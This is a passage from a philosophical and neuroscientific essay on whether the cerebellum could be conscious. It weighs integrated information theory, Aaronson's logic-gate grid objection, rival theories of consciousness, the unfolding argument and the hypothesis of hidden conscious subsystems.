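Nobody appears to have estimated Φ for real cerebellar wiring, and Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody can determine it precisely for a realistic system. An exact calculation involves comparing the ways a network can be divided in two. Tononi's model of 24 elements has about 8.4 million such divisions, and a network of 300 elements has more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

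Researchers would also have to choose a measure and a scale. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) compares several candidate measures, which differ in how they quantify the information lost in a cut. The result also depends on whether the elements are single neurons or groups of neurons, and on the length of each time step. Under the theory, the correct scale is the one that gives the highest Φ, so researchers would have to repeat an already impossible calculation at every scale.

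The closest thing to an estimate applies a simpler measure to a map of the mouse brain. In *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022) looked for groups of regions with strong connections in both directions. For any division of a network into two parts, they totaled the connections in each direction and took the smaller total, so a division with connections in only one direction scored zero. They then found the division of each network with the lowest score, much as one does when calculating Φ. Their algorithm made this practical for 213 regions in each hemisphere.

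The most strongly connected groups were mainly cortical regions. Thalamic regions joined them in slightly weaker groups, and the cerebellar cortex and nuclei scored much lower. When the team ignored the direction of connections, the strongest groups also included many other parts of the brain. This suggests that two-way connections help distinguish the cortex and thalamus from the rest of the brain.

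The direction of connections may not be what distinguishes the cerebellar cortex, however. No region in the map was connected in only one direction, and when direction was ignored, the second-strongest group included regions from every major division of the brain except the cerebellar cortex. So the cerebellar cortex seems to be weakly connected to the rest of the network whether or not direction is counted, and its low score is not just a result of one-way connections.

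These results support the claim that the cerebellum lies outside the brain's main complex. They show much less about whether it could form complexes of its own. Each point on the map is a whole region, so the analysis leaves out loops between cells and between neighbouring microzones. It also measures the strength of connections rather than their effects on the receiving cells.

A later human study doesn't fill the gap because it left out the cerebellum. Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, applied the method to brain scans of 352 people at rest and during seven tasks, covering 232 regions in the cortex and deeper structures. The strongest groups were again mostly cortical. They tended to include areas where electrical stimulation changes what people perceive, although this result was not statistically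 robust.

### The grid of logic gates

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that if a high Φ is enough for consciousness, some very simple devices should be conscious. He described a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers, chosen so that every group of outputs depends heavily on every group of inputs. DVD players use closely related arithmetic to correct errors. With a long enough list, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, although it only repeats the same multiplication.

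The example also exposed a gap in the definition of Φ. In Aaronson's first version of the system, every division tied for weakest link after the adjustment for size, but the unadjusted values differed enormously, and the definition didn't specify which to use. He had to halve the amount of information the system integrated to give it a definite Φ, which was still very high.

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and offered an even simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so changing either input always changes the output. In his view, a large enough physical grid of these gates would be conscious, even if it did nothing useful.

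The Φ of such a grid is roughly the square root of the number of gates. A grid of 10,000 gates has 100 rows, so a cut down the middle crosses about 100 connections. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows, so the same cut crosses about 1,000. The Φ of a single line of gates stays small however long the line is, because cutting one connection separates it into two halves. Φ also stays small for a collection of separate modules.

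Tononi argues in defence that intuition is a poor guide to which systems are conscious, just as people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He says a theory should be judged on established facts, such as the loss of consciousness in dreamless sleep and the contrast between the cortex and the cerebellum. He also argues that even looking at a blank wall is a richly structured experience, because every point is to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. In his view, something physical has to specify these relations, and a grid of connected elements could do it.

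Aaronson answers that we need clear cases to know what a theory is measuring. People would reject a new thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. He also finds the appeal to the cerebellum inconsistent, since nobody has directly observed that the cerebellum has no experience of its own. If common opinion is enough to establish that the cerebellum is unconscious, it should be enough to establish the same about the grid. He adds that a rope also has points to the left and right of one another, yet under the theory a line of gates is not conscious.

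Aaronson is right about the inconsistency. The clinical evidence shows at most that the cerebellum contributes little to the patient's experience. Tononi can fairly ask a theory to explain that, but he can't also treat the evidence as proof that the cerebellum has no separate experience.

The grid weakens the five-step argument less than it weakens the theory as a whole. Aaronson disputes the claim that a high Φ is sufficient for consciousness, but he allows that it might still be necessary. If it is necessary, a circuit with a low enough Φ could lack experience even though some circuits with a high Φ also do. But if the theory is wrong about the grid, there is less reason to trust it about what consciousness requires.

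The grid also raises a problem for the usual explanation of the cerebellum. In his reply to Aaronson, Tononi stresses that the cerebellum has no lateral connections among its basic modules. The grid has no long-distance connections either, yet its Φ grows with its size because every gate interacts with its neighbours. A lack of fibres between distant microzones is therefore not enough to keep the cerebellum's Φ low, and neighbouring microzones must also interact weakly.

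It's unclear whether they do. Gap junctions connect Golgi cells throughout the cerebellar cortex, for instance, and a large sheet of them is laid out somewhat like the grid. But gap junctions tend to even out differences between neighbours, whereas an XOR gate passes on every change, so the sheet's Φ might still be very low.

### Can the theory be tested?

The dispute over whether the theory is scientific became public in 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. In March 2025 a large group of critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that experiments had tested only loosely related predictions about the brain, and that the theory's core claims, including those about which simple devices are conscious, could not be tested even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute was between two paradigms, one that starts from experience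 and one that starts from what the brain does.

Researchers can test the theory's implication that the brain's capacity to integrate information should fall when consciousness fades. Tononi and Koch cite experiments in which researchers sent a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measured the complexity of the electrical response. The response was complex in every conscious person tested by 2015, and simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. This measure has helped assess patients who can't communicate. But *The Problem with Phi* points out that it gives little specific support to integrated information theory, because it would be reasonable to expect consciousness to require communication between brain regions even without the theory.

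A more demanding test appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of integrated information theory and of a rival theory agreed on their predictions in advance, and a consortium then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted about as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicted, but areas there did not stay synchronised as its supporters had expected. Because that prediction failed, it is too strong to call the theory untestable. But the consortium did not measure Φ, and supporters could give up the prediction about synchrony while still claiming that consciousness is integrated information.

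The theory's most distinctive predictions are harder to test. Tononi and Koch hold that a silent neuron can contribute to an experience because it could have fired, but that it stops contributing if a drug makes firing impossible. If researchers blocked a neuron that would have stayed silent anyway, the person would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed. The same would be true if a perfect recording replaced the cerebellum's output. Feedforward networks raise the same problem. Tononi and Koch accept that such a network could reproduce the behaviour of one with feedback, at least over a limited time, and still have a Φ of zero, so no test of behaviour could show that only the network with feedback was conscious.

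The cerebellum is a weak test of integrated information theory. Tononi knew about the clinical evidence when he proposed the theory, so explaining it was not a risky prediction. The rival theory in *The Problem with Phi* also explains it, using the amount of information that circulates in loops instead of integrated information. The cerebellum would be a better test if researchers could calculate a good approximation of Φ from a detailed map of its cells. If Φ were high, supporters would have to revise the measure or accept that the cerebellum might be conscious. A low value would confirm their account of the wiring, but it wouldn't show that wiring with a low Φ lacks consciousness.

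## What other theories say the cerebellum lacks

Most other leading theories also tie consciousness to the cortex, but they require different things of a conscious system, so step 3 has several rival versions. Few theorists have applied their requirements to the cerebellum in any detail. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by supporters of five theories, and only Boly, who speaks for integrated information theory, mentions the cerebellum. For the other four, one has to check whether the cerebellum has the feature that each theory requires.

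### Feedback and excitatory loops

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory from experiments on vision. When a picture appears, signals sweep forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second, and cells respond to colours, edges and motion. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and this exchange combines the features into objects. Lamme thinks the exchange is enough for a person to see the picture, even if they never attend to it and can't report it. The forward sweep alone is not enough, since it also occurs under anaesthesia. The cortical area for faces responds even to faces that people don't see, and they see a face only when that area interacts with earlier ones.

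The cerebellum has feedback onto earlier stages, which it should lack if Lamme is right. Golgi cells inhibit the granule cells that drive them, and some cells in the nuclei send a copy of the cerebellum's output back to its input layer.

Lamme accepts that the requirement is too loose, because neurons in the spinal cord also interact recurrently and some recurrence probably persists even in deep unconsciousness. Lamme calls this the missing ingredient problem. *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (Storm, Klink and colleagues, 2024) reports Lamme's suggestion that the missing ingredient is plasticity. When two connected neurons are active together, the connection between them tends to strengthen, and recurrent exchanges create the conditions for this. But the cerebellum is one of the brain's main sites of learning. Its best-known form of learning weakens synapses,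 so Lamme could exclude it by requiring synapses to strengthen, but it is hard to see why experience should depend on the direction of the change.

Requiring the loop to be a certain size might work better. Lamme once thought that feedback had to reach the first visual area of the cortex, but he no longer thinks so. Mudrik and a co-author ask how many neurons and areas a conscious loop needs. If the loop must directly connect several distant regions, the cerebellum does not meet the requirement.

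Orpwood proposes a narrower requirement, that a network's output must directly excite the same network again. Suppose a network in the colour area recognises a pattern of input as blue. It responds with its own pattern of firing, which represents blue to that network. Much of this output goes straight back to the cells that produced it, since about half the inputs to a pyramidal cell, the cortex's main excitatory cell, come from other pyramidal cells nearby. Orpwood argues that the network then interprets its own depiction of blue and so gains information about how blue seems to it, as well as which colour it is. Orpwood identifies this information about how blue seems with the experience, but concedes that one can still ask why any of this would feel like something.

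In Orpwood's account, the cerebellum can't sustain activity because its feedback is only inhibitory, and this may explain why nobody is aware of what it does. The anatomy supports the central point, since granule cells have no known purely excitatory loops. But the loop from the nuclei back to the granule cells does reinforce activity. It also returns a copy of the cerebellum's output to cells that respond to it, which looks rather like a network interpreting its own output. Orpwood could answer that this route is too indirect, but the argument about depiction doesn't explain why that should matter.

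The proposal also applies outside the cortex. In one part of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, about 80% of the cells are of a type that excite one another through many connections, and Orpwood thinks this could produce emotional feelings. The densely connected region of the hippocampus seems to qualify too. This makes the idea more informative than a rule that only the cortex is conscious, because researchers could prove it wrong in more places.

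### Broadcast, self-monitoring and prediction

According to global workspace theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work without sharing their results. Information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long axons amplifies it and makes it available across the brain, so that a person can remember it, talk about it or plan with it. Stanislas Dehaene, who helped to develop the theory, cites an experiment in which monkeys reported whether they had seen a faint dot. Their visual areas could respond strongly even when they reported seeing nothing. Activity in the prefrontal cortex surged when the monkeys reported a dot, even on trials without one.

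According to global workspace theory, the cerebellum lacks the means to broadcast information. Few direct connections link its distant regions, which fits this view well. Dehaene also argues that information stored only in the strengths of synapses stays unconscious, and the cerebellum stores much of what it learns this way. However, Storm and colleagues include the cerebellar nuclei among the structures whose loops with the cortex help to sustain activity, and they consider such loops consistent with a workspace. The nuclei might therefore support the workspace, or even belong to it, while the granule cells carry out one specialised process among many.

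The workspace explanation doesn't depend on the cerebellum being feedforward. Under this theory, a module full of excitatory loops would also be unconscious if nothing broadcast its results.

According to higher-order theories, a system is conscious only if it represents its own states. Stephen Fleming, who supports these theories, uses the example of a red apple. Representing the apple may be enough for a person to pick it up and eat it, but the person experiences it only if the brain also represents that it is representing the apple. In Fleming's own version, the brain tracks how reliable its perceptions are, which helps it tell a real apple from noise.

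Higher-order theory's requirement concerns what signals represent, so a wiring diagram can't show whether the cerebellum meets it. The cerebellum receives copies of its own commands, but a copy of a command to blink is not an estimate of how reliable that command is. Fleming acknowledges that the theory does not yet specify an area that researchers could inactivate to test it, so its supporters could reconcile it with almost any finding about the cerebellum.

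An experiment could still narrow the question by testing whether people with cerebellar damage monitor their perceptions normally. Researchers can ask people to make a perceptual judgement and rate their confidence in it, then measure how well confidence tracks accuracy. In similar tasks, magnetic stimulation of parts of the prefrontal cortex has changed confidence without changing performance.

The cerebellum is a problem for theories based on prediction, because predicting the consequences of movement is one of the things it does best. Supporters of one such theory, neurorepresentationalism, describe conscious experience as a survey of the body and its surroundings that draws on several senses at once. On their account, this requires a hierarchy of areas for each sense, with feedback within each hierarchy and connections between the hierarchies. Storm and colleagues say the cerebellum can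 generate predictions but lacks this arrangement.

They are right that the cerebellum has no separate hierarchies for sight, hearing and touch, although a granule cell may combine signals from different sources. But the required arrangement closely resembles that of the cortex, so it is unsurprising that the cerebellum lacks it.

### Special cells and electric fields

Dendritic integration theory focuses on large pyramidal cells in the fifth layer of the cortex, which have two sets of dendrites. The lower set mainly receives signals about what is happening now, and the upper set mainly receives feedback from elsewhere in the brain. When both are active, the cell can fire a rapid burst. In experiments mostly on rodents, anaesthetics disconnected the upper dendrites from the lower ones, and suppressing electrical spikes in the upper dendrites suppressed perception. Supporters conclude that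 these cells join the cortex's internal loops to its loops through the thalamus, and that consciousness in mammals needs both kinds of loop.

The cerebellum has no pyramidal cells, so it lacks the feature this theory requires by definition, though Storm and colleagues' summary of the theory doesn't discuss the cerebellum. Like pyramidal cells, Purkinje cells combine two very different inputs, in their case from parallel fibres and a climbing fibre. They don't qualify if what matters is the cell's place in loops between the cortex and thalamus, but they are harder to exclude if what matters is how a single cell combines two streams of information.

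In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) proposes that the electromagnetic field generated by the brain's neurons is the physical basis of consciousness. Neurons that fire in synchrony contribute most to this field because their individual fields add up. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025), McFadden calls synchronous firing the most reliable correlate of consciousness. When people look at a drawing that can appear as either a vase or two faces, for instance, patterns of synchrony correlate with which one they see. But synchrony is not enough for consciousness, since people are unconscious during a generalised seizure, Boly's example, even though their neurons fire intensely and in step.

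According to McFadden's *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, electrical and magnetic sensors outside the head don't detect the cerebellum's activity, which suggests that its information never reaches the brain's global field. The cerebellum's tight folds may make neighbouring currents run in opposite directions and cancel out, or its neurons may not fire in synchrony.

The suggestion about synchrony is doubtful, because Purkinje cells in the same microzone tend to fire together. Folding could explain why the field is weak at a distance, but McFadden accepts that electrodes inside the cerebellum record local fields of typical strength. The theory therefore has to explain why a field must reach across the brain to be conscious. If sensors outside the head could detect the cerebellum, McFadden would also lose his main evidence.

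Perez Velazquez, Mateos and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon*, take a different approach to synchrony. They propose that conscious brains have many possible arrangements of active connections. If a set of brain networks has N possible pairs, and p of those pairs are active together, the number of arrangements is

C = N! / (p! (N − p)!)

The index C is the number of ways to choose the active pairs of networks from all possible pairs. It is small when hardly any pairs are active, or when nearly all are, as in a seizure, and it peaks in between. For a given number of networks, C depends only on how many pairs are active, not on which ones. For example, six networks make 15 possible pairs. Six of those pairs are active if the networks form two separate, fully connected groups of three, and also if they form a single ring. C is 5,005 in both cases,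 so it can't detect the modularity that other theorists consider crucial. Perez Velazquez and colleagues treat consciousness as a property of the whole brain, and their index gives no particular reason for the cerebellum to matter less than the cortex.

### Feeling in the brainstem

All the accounts so far focus mainly on the cortex and its connections. A minority of researchers think the most basic feelings arise in the brainstem and other structures beneath the cortex. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes how the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week in 2004 with five families whose children had hydranencephaly, a condition in which a child is born without a cerebral cortex. The children giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to what happened around them, and Merker couldn't believe that they felt nothing.

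The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who has also spent time with such children, argues that consciousness researchers have focused too much on vision, which can work unconsciously. He thinks feelings are conscious by nature and evolved because animals must keep choosing among competing needs, such as food, sleep and safety. Merker adds that experience is unified because the cortex passes its results down to a bottleneck deep in the brain.

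Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, replies that behaviour can be misleading. Some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to objects they insist they can't see, and the children's reactions could be unconscious too. Michel would reconsider if stimulating a deeper structure restored the feeling of pain in someone who had lost it through cortical damage. A new technique that focuses ultrasound through the skull may make such tests possible. A positive result would be much stronger evidence than the children's behaviour, because an adult could say what they felt.

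Merker and Solms don't comment on the cerebellum in the article. On their view, it presumably lacks the function needed for consciousness rather than a type of wiring, since it neither ranks the body's needs nor gathers the brain's activity into one place. The anatomy is compatible with this. The cerebellum is connected to structures that regulate arousal and bodily needs, but its many parallel channels make it a poor candidate for the place where the brain's activity comes together.

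Children with hydranencephaly usually have a cerebellum, so their condition doesn't rule out that it contributes to consciousness. People with cerebellar agenesis show that the cerebellum is unnecessary when the cortex is present, but nobody has studied a person who lacks both. If Merker and Solms are right, neuron numbers matter even less than the cerebellum suggests, because everything outside the cortex and cerebellum contains under 1% of the brain's neurons. It would then be harder to rule out consciousness in a small deep circuit than in a large cerebellar one.

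### Why one comparison cannot choose between them

The cerebellum and cortex differ in their excitatory loops, long-range connections, cell types, regional variety and functions. Any one of these five differences, or any combination of them, could explain why the cerebellum lacks consciousness. That gives 31 possible explanations, and this single comparison fits all of them equally well.

Comparisons within the cortex are more informative because they keep the cells and their connections the same. Lamme cites an experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues that used notched shapes arranged so that people see the edges of a figure that isn't there. Sometimes a second image (a mask) followed the shapes and interfered with perception. At other times participants were still occupied with an earlier target, which often makes people miss what comes next. In both conditions, the researchers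 could still detect the shapes' contrast in visual-cortex activity. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory figure, but distraction did not.

This suggests that combining features depends on recurrence and not on attention, but it doesn't show what the distracted participants experienced. Lamme would say that they saw the figure but couldn't report it. Supporters of workspace and higher-order theories would say that the participants' brains processed it unconsciously. Even a well-controlled experiment doesn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about when an unreported figure counts as seen.

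Brain structures that have only some of the features the cerebellum lacks could also help show which of them might matter for consciousness. The amygdala and parts of the hippocampus have local excitatory loops but lack the cortex's full set of areas. The frontal cortex has loops and long-range connections, although researchers disagree about whether it contributes to ordinary experience. Such cases would narrow the possibilities more than further evidence that people can live without a cerebellum.

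### The unfolding argument

A more general objection applies to every theory that makes recurrence essential. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains that, for any recurrent network running for a limited time, there is a feedforward network that produces the same output. The feedforward network has one layer for each time step, and each layer contains a copy of every cell in the original network. A signal that would have returned to an earlier cell goes instead to that cell's copy in the next layer, so signals travel only forwards. A recurrent network of 100 cells that runs for 50 steps becomes 50 layers of 100 cells, or 5,000 cells in all.

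Unrolling one second of human brain activity in one-millisecond steps would take a thousand copies of all 86 billion neurons, but the argument is about what is possible in principle.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a small example of how systems can behave alike but differ in integration. In one network, each of four units takes input from the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, with occasional errors. After two steps, unit 1's starting state has returned to it by three routes. Every other unit's starting state has reached unit 1 by two routes, which cancel out. Apart from errors, unit 1 is therefore back in its starting state.

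The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before, correctly about 70% of the time. After two steps, the third unit matches the first unit's original state about 58% of the time, exactly as often as unit 1 in the recurrent network matches its own state from two steps earlier. Yet the recurrent network has an integrated information of 0.28 bits and the chain has none. The networks are equally reliable only at this delay, so also testing them after one or three steps could distinguish them. A fully unrolled copy of the recurrent network would match it at every step for which the copy had a layer.

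Doerig and colleagues based an argument about consciousness on this possibility in 2019. As *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) summarises it, any conscious system with feedback and a Φ above zero has a possible feedforward twin with the same behaviour and a Φ of zero. The twin would describe its experiences in the same words as the original. If researchers accept those words as evidence of consciousness, any theory on which the twin is unconscious is false. If they reject them, they need to explain why they accept the same words from the original system. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or scientifically untestable.

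Tononi and Koch accept that such twins are possible, but still think behaviour offers a good first guess about consciousness in people and other evolved organisms. They propose that researchers learn what consciousness depends on in people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply the result to unfamiliar systems. This is reasonable, but it works only if evidence from people can separate recurrence from everything that accompanies it.

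Researchers can also look inside the brain and change it. Lamme suggests using drugs or light to selectively block feedback connections and testing whether conscious perception survives. The experiment would not substitute a feedforward network that produces the same behavior, so a person's reports could change. The unfolding argument therefore doesn't make theories about recurrence untestable in brains, but it limits what those tests can show about a system with a different design.

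A supporter of recurrence could also agree that the feedforward twin is conscious. In a table of each theory's commitments, Mudrik and colleagues classify recurrent processing theory as functionalist, meaning that it ties consciousness to what a process does. On this reading, the relevant functions happen to depend on recurrence in most brains, but a feedforward network that combined features in the same way might also have experiences. Checking a circuit for loops would then be a poor way to rule out experience.

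These replies differ over what consciousness depends on. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish several levels for describing a system, including its behaviour, its computations and its internal causal structure. If consciousness depends on behaviour, the twins must be alike in that respect, but if it depends on causal structure, they can differ. The answer is less clear for computation. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) treats a recurrent network and its unrolled copy as computationally equivalent but different in implementation. Someone who thinks the exact sequence of internal operations matters could still count that sequence as part of the computation.

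The cerebellum can't show whether consciousness depends on what a structure does or how it is wired, because it differs from the cortex in both. Its apparent lack of experience could be due to either difference.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses recurrence as a possible requirement for consciousness but replies that "there may be forms of consciousness which are feedforward", since experience may not always involve memory. A brief flash, for example, might be an experience even if no trace of it lasted. Chalmers still considers it reasonable to give at least a one-in-three chance that recurrence is necessary. At one in three, a version of step 4 that relied on recurrence alone would be far weaker than the 80% used earlier for illustration.

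The case against consciousness in the cerebellum is stronger because the cerebellum appears to lack several features at once. If local excitatory loops, broadcast and self-monitoring each had an independent one-in-three chance of being necessary for consciousness, the chance that at least one was necessary would be about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, since these requirements overlap, but someone can doubt every individual theory and still think the cerebellum is unlikely to be conscious. They would have less reason to think this about a circuit that lacks only one of the features.

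### A modular circuit with loops

A circuit of many small modules that hardly interact, each with strong excitatory loops inside, would share the cerebellum's modularity but not its lack of local excitatory recurrence. Dehaene objects that recurrent processing theory could allow each sensory area to have a separate experience, and the same reasoning would apply to each of these modules. The table shows what the theories imply. A "no" in the third column means only that the supporters' statements discussed here leave the cerebellum out.

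| Theory | What the cerebellum would lack | Explicit about the cerebellum? | Implication for the modular circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Integration across modules | Yes | Many separate subjects, each with a low Φ if its module is small |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback of the right kind or extent | No | Each module might have an experience |
| Local excitatory feedback | Direct excitation of a network by its own output | Yes | Each module could have an experience if it had learned to recognise its own output |
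| Global workspace | Brain-wide broadcast | No | No experience |
| Higher-order | Representation of its own states | No | Depends on what the modules represent |
| Neurorepresentationalism | A joint survey from several senses | Yes | No experience |
| Dendritic integration | Pyramidal cells that join cortical and thalamic loops | No | No experience without equivalent cells and loops |
| Electromagnetic field | A synchronised field that reaches across the brain | Yes | Depends on the physical field, not on the loops alone |
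| Feeling in the brainstem | A role in ranking needs and producing feelings | No | Depends on what the circuit does |

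## Whether the cerebellum could have experience of its own

Most theories of consciousness give some reason to think that the cerebellum feels nothing, but researchers developed them largely from people's reports of their own experience. Step 4 concerns experience that the reporting person could not know about, so this evidence is only indirectly relevant to it.

### A consciousness the patient never knew of

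Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. It might have a separate experience as rich as the cortex's, in which case removing it would destroy that experience without the patient knowing. Dreamless sleep might likewise involve experiences that nobody remembers. Aaronson doesn't argue that either suggestion is true, but he finds a conscious cerebellum far more plausible than Tononi's conscious grid of logic gates, since neuroscientists might one day discover hidden forms of intelligence in the cerebellum.

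A short calculation shows why patients' reports can't decide the matter. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio

P(report | hypothesis is true) / P(report | hypothesis is false)

Reports from people who have lost their cerebellum are not evidence about whether it had experience of its own, because the same cortex would receive the same signals and produce the same words either way. Suppose that 95% of these people would say that no kind of experience is missing if the cerebellum had none of its own. The figure would still be 95% if it did, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who starts with a 10% credence in a separate experience should still have a 10% credence however many patients they hear from.

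Reports are much more informative about the patient's own experience. Suppose only 30% of patients would say nothing was missing if the cerebellum had contributed a lot to their experience. The ratio is then 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, so one such report lowers a credence of 50% to 24%, and three independent reports lower it to 3%. The testimony that makes step 2 probable therefore has no direct effect on step 4.

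A possibility between these two is that the cerebellum contributes something to a person's experience that the person never notices. Reports wouldn't reveal that either. Shiller argues in *Hidden Qualia* that we should be open to there being more to our current experience than we are aware of.

### A circular argument

Tononi treats the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as a largely uncontroversial fact, and he supports his theory by pointing out that it implies this fact. It is then circular to use the theory to show that the cerebellum has no separate experience.

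One option is to start from the weaker fact that losing the cerebellum hardly changes the patient's experience. Integrated information theory explains this by placing the cerebellum outside the brain's main complex. But that explanation works equally well whether the cerebellum forms no complexes of its own, many tiny ones or a few large ones, so its success is not evidence against the cerebellum having experience of its own. Muehlhauser writes in the *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* that the theory's supporters seem to accept that many brain processes usually considered unconscious are conscious without the person knowing it.

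Supporters could also try to derive the theory from the nature of experience, without using the cerebellum as evidence. Tononi starts from axioms, such as that every experience is unified. Virgil Griffith, who had worked on the theory for years as Koch's doctoral student, appealed to these axioms in two suggested replies to Aaronson. Aaronson, in *Integrated Information Theory*, responded that this missed his point, which was to ask whether people may test the axioms against their prior beliefs about which things are conscious, as Tononi had done with the cerebellum but not with the grid. Aaronson also could find no derivation of the formula for Φ from the axioms, and Griffith agreed that this was a gap in the theory.

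Evidence from sleep and anaesthesia offers a better way to avoid the circular reasoning. If a theory can explain why people report no experience after dreamless sleep, it gains support that doesn't depend on the cerebellum. Aaronson suggests that the sleepers might have forgotten their experiences, but researchers can wake people at many different moments and compare those who report dreams with those who don't. Aaronson himself lists people under anaesthesia as clearly unconscious. But all these tests use brains that can report experience at least some of the time, which the cerebellum never can.

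### The argument for conscious subsystems

Aaronson's suggestion is a special case of a broader idea. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the hypothesis that brains have parts with experiences that the reporting person can't access. They set out this argument for it:

1. Some parts of the brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
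2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of the brain are conscious.

The hypothesis could have large consequences even if it is improbable, because a brain might have so many of these parts. Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Suppose someone gives each of the two premises a 5% chance of being true and, if both are, a 5% chance that the whole human brain divides into conscious groups of 10,000 neurons. Fischer and colleagues calculate that this person should expect a human brain to contain about 1,076 conscious subjects on average. The cerebellum matters most in this calculation because it has 80% of the brain's neurons, and so about 860 of the expected subjects.

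A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block gives the second premise some support. In it, each of a billion people in China uses a radio to play the part of a brain cell, and together they reproduce the workings of someone's mind for an hour. If the whole system were conscious, the people in it would surely still be conscious. Some philosophers avoid this result by adopting a rule that no conscious system can contain another.

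Such a rule does little to defend step 4. If the cerebellum contributes nothing to the person's experience, it isn't part of the system that has that experience, and the rule doesn't apply to it. Integrated information theory's ban on overlapping complexes has the same limitation. Stronger evidence for step 2 therefore makes these rules less useful for excluding a separate experience in the cerebellum.

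### Correlates of report

Fischer and colleagues put very little credence in the argument, mainly because they doubt that parts of the brain would be conscious in isolation. They point out that many theories of consciousness are claims about what accompanies reported experience in people. If people report seeing a picture whenever recurrent processing occurs, it doesn't follow that everything with recurrent processing is conscious. Otherwise electrons might be conscious, since they influence other particles that influence them in turn. A theory that covers systems unable to report has to explain what consciousness is, and theories that attempt this are much more speculative.

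Granule cells and Golgi cells in the cerebellum form recurrent loops, but that alone is little reason to think the cerebellum has experience.

However, it also weakens step 4, because if the presence of a feature doesn't show that a system is conscious, its absence doesn't show that the system is unconscious. Brain-wide broadcast, for instance, might be necessary for reporting an experience but not for having one. The cerebellum's lack of broadcast would then explain why nobody hears about any experiences it has, but it wouldn't be evidence that it has none.

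### What functionalism implies

Fischer and colleagues' other objection draws on functionalism, which in its standard form holds that a state is a pain or a perception because of how it relates to the senses, to behaviour and to other mental states. On this view, having as many neurons as an insect isn't enough to make a piece of human brain conscious. Unlike the insect's brain, which evolved to run a whole animal, each piece of a human brain evolved to do a limited job for the rest of the brain.

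The cerebellum has some of the right relations. In the blinking experiment, a cerebellar module receives signals from the senses and helps produce a well-timed movement. But nothing between the signals and the movement obviously resembles a mental state. As far as anyone knows, the module doesn't weigh the puff of air against hunger or choose between blinking and turning away. Fischer and colleagues suggest that experience or valence may require functions such as selective attention, executive control, and flexible approach and avoidance. Nobody has shown that a cerebellar module performs any of these by itself.

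The comparison with insects seems especially weak for the cerebellum. It has roughly one Purkinje cell for every 4,600 neurons, so a typical group of 10,000 neighbouring neurons would include about two Purkinje cells. Nearly all the others would be granule cells, which don't excite one another. An insect with the same number of neurons can find food and a mate. Fischer and colleagues add that a larger brain may use its extra neurons to make finer distinctions rather than to repeat the same functions thousands of times. Theorists think granule cells provide these finer distinctions.

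For a functionalist, this is a good reason to accept step 4. It is less convincing for the parts of the cerebellum active during language and social tasks, because nobody knows what they do. It gives people who reject functionalism, including Tononi and Koch, no reason to accept the step.

### People who have lost the cortex

If the cerebellum had its own consciousness, signs of it might appear in people who have lost the cortex but kept the cerebellum. Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex typically enter a vegetative state, awake but unresponsive. But Coppola found that the reported cases mostly involve poisoning or metabolic failure, which probably harm other parts of the brain too. A conscious cerebellum might also be unable to produce such signs, since it mostly adjusts movements that other structures begin. So the absence of signs is only weak evidence against a separate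 experience.

Children with hydranencephaly show signs of awareness. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) includes a scan of one child with an intact cerebellum and brainstem, some remnants of cortex, and fluid filling the rest of the skull. Merker also read more than 26,000 emails between parents and carers of such children. Some of the children had learned to turn on a favourite toy with a switch. Many had absence seizures, which briefly interrupt awareness, and their parents could tell when a child had "gone" and when the child was back. Coppola cites a survey of more than 100 carers in which 91% said the child recognised family members and a similar proportion said the child could not locate pain in the body.

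The remnants of cortex probably don't explain these abilities. The children generally hear better than they see, even though the auditory cortex rarely survives and some of the visual cortex often does. Coppola also describes a girl who could recognise her mother's voice and play with her, although her doctors said she had no cortex at all.

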